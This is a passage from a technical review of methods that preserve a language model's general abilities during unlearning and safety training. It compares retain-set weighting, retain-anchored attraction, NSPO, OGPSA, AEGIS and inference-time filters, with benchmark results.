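Here $\mu_f$ is the average representation of the forget set and $\Sigma_f$ describes how its examples vary. A gap counts for more in directions where the forget examples hardly differ from one another. The researchers then rank the retained examples from nearest to furthest and give each a sampling weight of

$$w(x) = 1 + \beta\,\max\!\left(0,\; 1-\frac{\text{rank}(x)}{\lceil \alpha |D_R| \rceil}\right),$$

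where $\alpha$ is the share of examples to emphasise and $\beta$ the strength of the emphasis. With 1,000 retained examples, $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\beta = 3$, the nearest example is almost four times as likely to be drawn as a distant one. The nearest 100 examples supply about 22% of the draws instead of 10%.

The experiment measured the effect by training Llama-3-8B to forget facts about real people, with and without this weighting. The table gives word overlap with the correct answers, on a scale from 0 to 100. The average for forgotten facts includes the adversarial prompts. PPO, like GRPO, is a reinforcement-learning algorithm.

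| Training | Retained examples | Forgotten facts, average | Forgotten facts, adversarial prompts | Neighbouring facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 76.9 | 74.7 | 87.6 |
| PPO | Drawn evenly | 24.0 | 26.8 | 61.6 |
| PPO | Weighted | 23.7 | 32.5 | 67.7 |
| GRPO | Drawn evenly | 22.1 | 31.5 | 65.3 |
| GRPO | Weighted | 22.6 | 34.0 | 71.1 |

Weighting recovered about a quarter of the loss on neighbouring facts. Average forgetting barely changed, so weaker unlearning probably doesn't explain most of the recovery. But adversarial prompts drew out more of the forgotten facts, so the weighting may have made the unlearning easier to bypass.

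The method takes little compute because it needs only one pass through the retained examples. The distances changed little during training, so the researchers didn't need to recalculate them. However, weighting can't protect a subject that the retained examples don't cover. Xu and colleagues don't say whether the neighbouring questions in the test also appear in the retain set. They give MMLU and reasoning scores only for the complete system, so the results don't show whether the sampling helped abilities outside the retain set.

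### Moving hazardous text towards ordinary text

*RA²*, also from October 2026, keeps the usual WikiText retain set but treats the forget set differently. RMU pushes the model's activations on hazardous text in a random direction, and it can do the same to activations on a harmless question that mentions a hazardous subject. An RMU model correctly answered which pigment makes plants green, but it produced gibberish when the researchers added an introduction containing terms such as "biosecurity".

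The method in *RA²*, retain-anchored attraction, moves those activations towards anchors, which are 5,000 stored activations from the WikiText passages, chosen to lie far apart. For each token of hazardous text, it trains the model to move the token's activation towards the three nearest anchors. At the next layer, it keeps the activations on WikiText close to the original model's. The table gives the percentage of multiple-choice questions that Zephyr-7B answered correctly; guessing would score about 25%.

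| Test | Original model | RMU | Retain-anchored attraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hazardous biology | 63.7 | 28.6 | 29.8 |
| MMLU | 58.1 | 56.5 | 56.6 |
| MMLU with content related to the forget set inserted | 61.1 | 52.6 | 56.9 |
| MMLU after a hazardous question | 55.9 | 29.5 | 42.2 |

To test whether the destination mattered, the researchers trained the model to push hazardous activations away from the anchors instead of toward them. Forgetting and ordinary MMLU scores stayed almost the same, but accuracy after a hazardous question fell from 43.0% to 24.0%. Both versions used the same retain set, so some damage near the forget set depends on how a method forgets. Adding retained examples may not be the best way to prevent that damage.

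In the experiment mentioned earlier, the MMLU score did not decline steadily as the retain set shrank from 500 WikiText passages to 25. It was 56.6% with 500 passages, 52.9% with 250, 55.9% with 100, 54.9% with 50 and 56.0% with 25. The total number of training presentations stayed the same, so the model saw each of the 25 passages twenty times as often as each of the 500.

Accuracy after a hazardous question rose from 41.8% with a retain set of 500 passages to 51.8% with one of 25. But the researchers don't report how much the models forgot with each retain set, so weaker forgetting could explain the rise. In another experiment of theirs, a version that forgot less also scored higher on this test.

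The MMLU questions were not in the retain set, so these results show protection outside the sample. That protection was limited, because a hazardous question still lowered accuracy on the next one by almost 14 points compared with the original model. The tests mostly place hazardous material beside ordinary exam questions, so they provide less evidence about harmless questions that are themselves about viruses, such as how flu enters a cell. Training took about five minutes, compared with under two for RMU, and needed 50% more memory.

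### Filtering safety updates through general data

Null-space projection, which AlphaEdit uses for factual edits, can also restrict safety training. *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization* (Niu, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses it in place of a KL penalty in reinforcement learning. The method, NSPO, runs the original model on 1,000 examples of general instructions, maths and programming, and stores the inputs to each weight matrix. From these it builds the same kind of projection matrix as AlphaEdit, $P = \hat U \hat U^{\top}$, where the columns of $\hat U$ are the directions along which the inputs have almost no component (those with eigenvalues up to 0.0005). During safety training, it multiplies each gradient $G$ by $P$ before updating the weights.

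The filtered step can still improve safety. Its inner product with the unfiltered gradient is $\|G\hat U\|_F^2$, which is never negative, so to first order the step can't make the safety objective worse. The inner product is zero, though, if every useful change lies in a protected direction.

Niu and colleagues' proof covers only the stored inputs and their linear combinations, and only when the projection is exact, though they say it shows that the method preserves the model's "original core capabilities". A thousand examples contain far more tokens than a layer has input dimensions, so together they may use every input direction. The filter then depends on the cut-off and lets small changes through, much as AlphaEdit's does.

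The results are good even so. The table compares Llama-3-8B before training, after DPO on safe and unsafe answers, and after NSPO.

| Test | Link to the projection data | Original | DPO | NSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Successful harmful requests (HarmBench) | – | 7.5% | 5.7% | 0.2% |
| General instructions (AlpacaEval) | Related source | 96.2% | 93.6% | 93.2% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | Same source | 75.4% | 62.6% | 76.4% |
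| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | Same kind of task | 13.4% | 10.7% | 13.4% |
| MMLU | None stated | 63.8% | 57.8% | 63.6% |
| Graduate-level questions (SuperGPQA) | None stated | 23.2% | 21.1% | 22.5% |

The maths result is weak evidence of wider protection because the projection data included problems from the same collection. The last two rows are stronger evidence, since NSPO lost less than a point on each and DPO lost more. But none of the 14 benchmarks in the main results measures over-refusal, the most direct side effect of refusal training.

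DPO also differs from NSPO in its training algorithm. Niu and colleagues made a closer comparison by running the same reinforcement learning with no restriction, with a KL penalty and with projection. Without a restriction, the model became safe but lost general ability. The KL penalty preserved general ability but limited the safety gains, while projection did well on both. The strength of the KL penalty is unclear because the paper gives its coefficient as 0.1 in one place and 0.001 in another.

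They also varied the projection data, using general instructions, maths or programming alone, then a mixture of all three. The mixture gave the highest average score across the general benchmarks for both Llama and Qwen. This could be because varied data protects everything better, or because each kind of data mainly protects its own subject.

Increasing the sample from 500 to 2,000 examples improved general ability but reduced safety. A larger sample protects more directions, which leaves fewer for the safety update. Lowering the eigenvalue cut-off had the same effect. A developer who tried to cover every ability this way could leave too few directions for safety training, as happens when all three skills are protected in the three-weight model.

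The extra computation is small. A training step on Llama took 85 seconds, compared with 81 without any restriction and 108 with the KL penalty, which also has to run the reference model.

### Removing the overlap with reference gradients

Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, project updates differently. Their method, OGPSA, asks which small weight changes would affect the loss on a few sets of general examples. In the main version, one set covers helpfulness and the other truthfulness, with 200 examples each. The method calculates the gradient of the ordinary loss on each set and turns the gradients into perpendicular directions $u_1$ and $u_2$. It then subtracts the part of the safety gradient $g$ that lies along them:

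$$\tilde g = g - \langle g, u_1\rangle u_1 - \langle g, u_2\rangle u_2 .$$

Training uses $\tilde g$ in place of $g$. In the three-weight model, the safety gradient is $(1,1,1)$ and the first skill's gradient is $(1,0,0)$. Subtracting the overlap leaves $(0,1,1)$, so the first skill stays fixed and only the other two change. The method removes the overlap even when the overlap would have improved the protected skill.

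NSPO blocks many directions in every layer, whereas this version of OGPSA blocks only two directions among billions of weights. Sun and colleagues also claim less, calling their guarantee "a local first-order statement about the chosen reference losses" and warning that it doesn't cover every later test. It holds for a small step from the current weights, so the method has to recalculate the directions during training.

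The choice of reference data had clear effects. The table gives scores for Qwen2.5-7B after DPO. SimpleQA consists of short factual questions, HHH tests whether a model prefers helpful, honest and harmless answers, and IFEval tests whether it follows precise instructions.

| Reference data | SimpleQA | HHH | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, no safety training | 3.33 | 88.77 | 64.33 |
| None | 1.57 | 87.52 | 63.22 |
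| Helpfulness | 1.94 | 88.74 | 62.48 |
| Truthfulness | 3.17 | 87.54 | 61.74 |
| Both, averaged into one direction | 3.28 | 89.21 | 61.00 |
| Both, as two directions | 3.35 | 90.68 | 63.40 |

Helpfulness data restored the HHH score but did little for factual questions, and truthfulness data did the reverse. With only one direction, instruction following was slightly worse than with no projection, which may be another case of damage moving to an unprotected ability. The differences are small, though, and the table gives no error ranges. Sun and colleagues conclude that the reference data should match the abilities a developer wants to keep.

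Recalculating the directions also mattered. Doing so every five steps gave a SimpleQA score of 3.35, while calculating them only once gave 1.50, no better than without projection. NSPO's fixed filter may not fail in the same way, because a gradient describes the model only at its current weights, whereas if that filter were exact, the protected inputs would stay the same at every layer.

Qwen's results after supervised fine-tuning followed by DPO are the best evidence that OGPSA's protection extends beyond the reference data. Ordinary safety training lowered Qwen's IFEval score from 64.3 to 51.9, while training with OGPSA left it at 64.0. On AdvGLUE, which tests language tasks with deliberately misleading wording, the score fell from 77.6 to 66.9 without OGPSA and to 72.4 with it. Safety was about as good either way. On Llama, OGPSA recovered only part of the loss in instruction following,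 and the safety score on WildChat, one of four safety tests, was 45.8 with OGPSA compared with 59.4 without it. The main results include no dedicated maths or programming test.

Adding 10,000 general examples to DPO restored the SimpleQA score almost as well as OGPSA did, but cancelled most of the safety gain. OGPSA needs less data, but in supervised fine-tuning it took 2 hours 56 minutes, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes for plain safety training and 4 hours 5 minutes with the general examples.

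### Doing without preservation data

Some researchers try to avoid choosing a sample at all. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, argue that retained examples can bias an image generator or accidentally reteach it the erased concept. They instead penalise the distance between the new weights and the old ones:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{retain}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\|\theta - \theta_0\|_2^2 .$$

AEGIS removes the part of this pull towards the old weights that conflicts with erasure. The paper reports that attacks recovered Van Gogh's style about 24% less often than with earlier methods, with little effect on other concepts. No retained examples protect those other concepts, so any test of them measures unprotected abilities.

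The penalty's weakness is that it treats every weight as equally important. In the three-weight model, the smallest change lowered all three skills by 1, including any that users needed most. Shenfeld and colleagues found that the change in the model's outputs predicted forgetting much better than the size of the weight change did.

A more selective forgetting loss can reduce the damage that preservation data has to repair. In Xu and colleagues' answers about real people, fewer than 10% of the tokens conveyed the facts to forget. Software that recognises names picked out those tokens. Training then penalised them, rewarded refusals and left other words alone. Under GRPO, this lowered the score on forgotten facts from 32.5 to 25.6, while the score on neighbouring facts fell only from 71.9 to 70.4.

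But choosing the right tokens doesn't stop the weight change from affecting other facts. When Xu and colleagues also trained the model to be uncertain at those tokens, the score on neighbouring facts fell from 70.4 to 65.3. They still needed a retain set, and used the sampling described above to repair this damage. Selecting tokens would also be harder for hazardous instructions, where the danger may lie in a sequence of ordinary words rather than a name or date.

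Training fewer weights isn't a dependable solution either. When *RA²* updated only one layer, the model kept almost all of its hazardous knowledge. Sun and colleagues tried LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. After supervised fine-tuning and DPO, Llama's IFEval score fell from 67.3 to 16.8 with LoRA and to 43.3 with ordinary training. The training settings may explain some of the difference between the two methods, but LoRA clearly didn't prevent the damage.

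Developers can also leave the weights unchanged and intervene when someone uses the model. CARE does this for images, and *CURaTE* does it for text by checking each prompt against a stored list. When Upman and colleagues erased Snoopy with CARE, the FID for images of dogs was 1.95, compared with 19.6 to 43.3 for three methods that trained the model. Negative prompting, which tells an image generator what to avoid and also leaves the weights unchanged, scored 67.5, so the intervention still has to be selective.

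With a filter like *CURaTE*'s, any prompt that doesn't trigger the filter gets the original model's answer, whatever its subject. A developer then has to test for false alarms instead of lost knowledge. However, the unwanted knowledge remains in the model. A company that runs the model on its own servers may accept this, but if it releases the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter.
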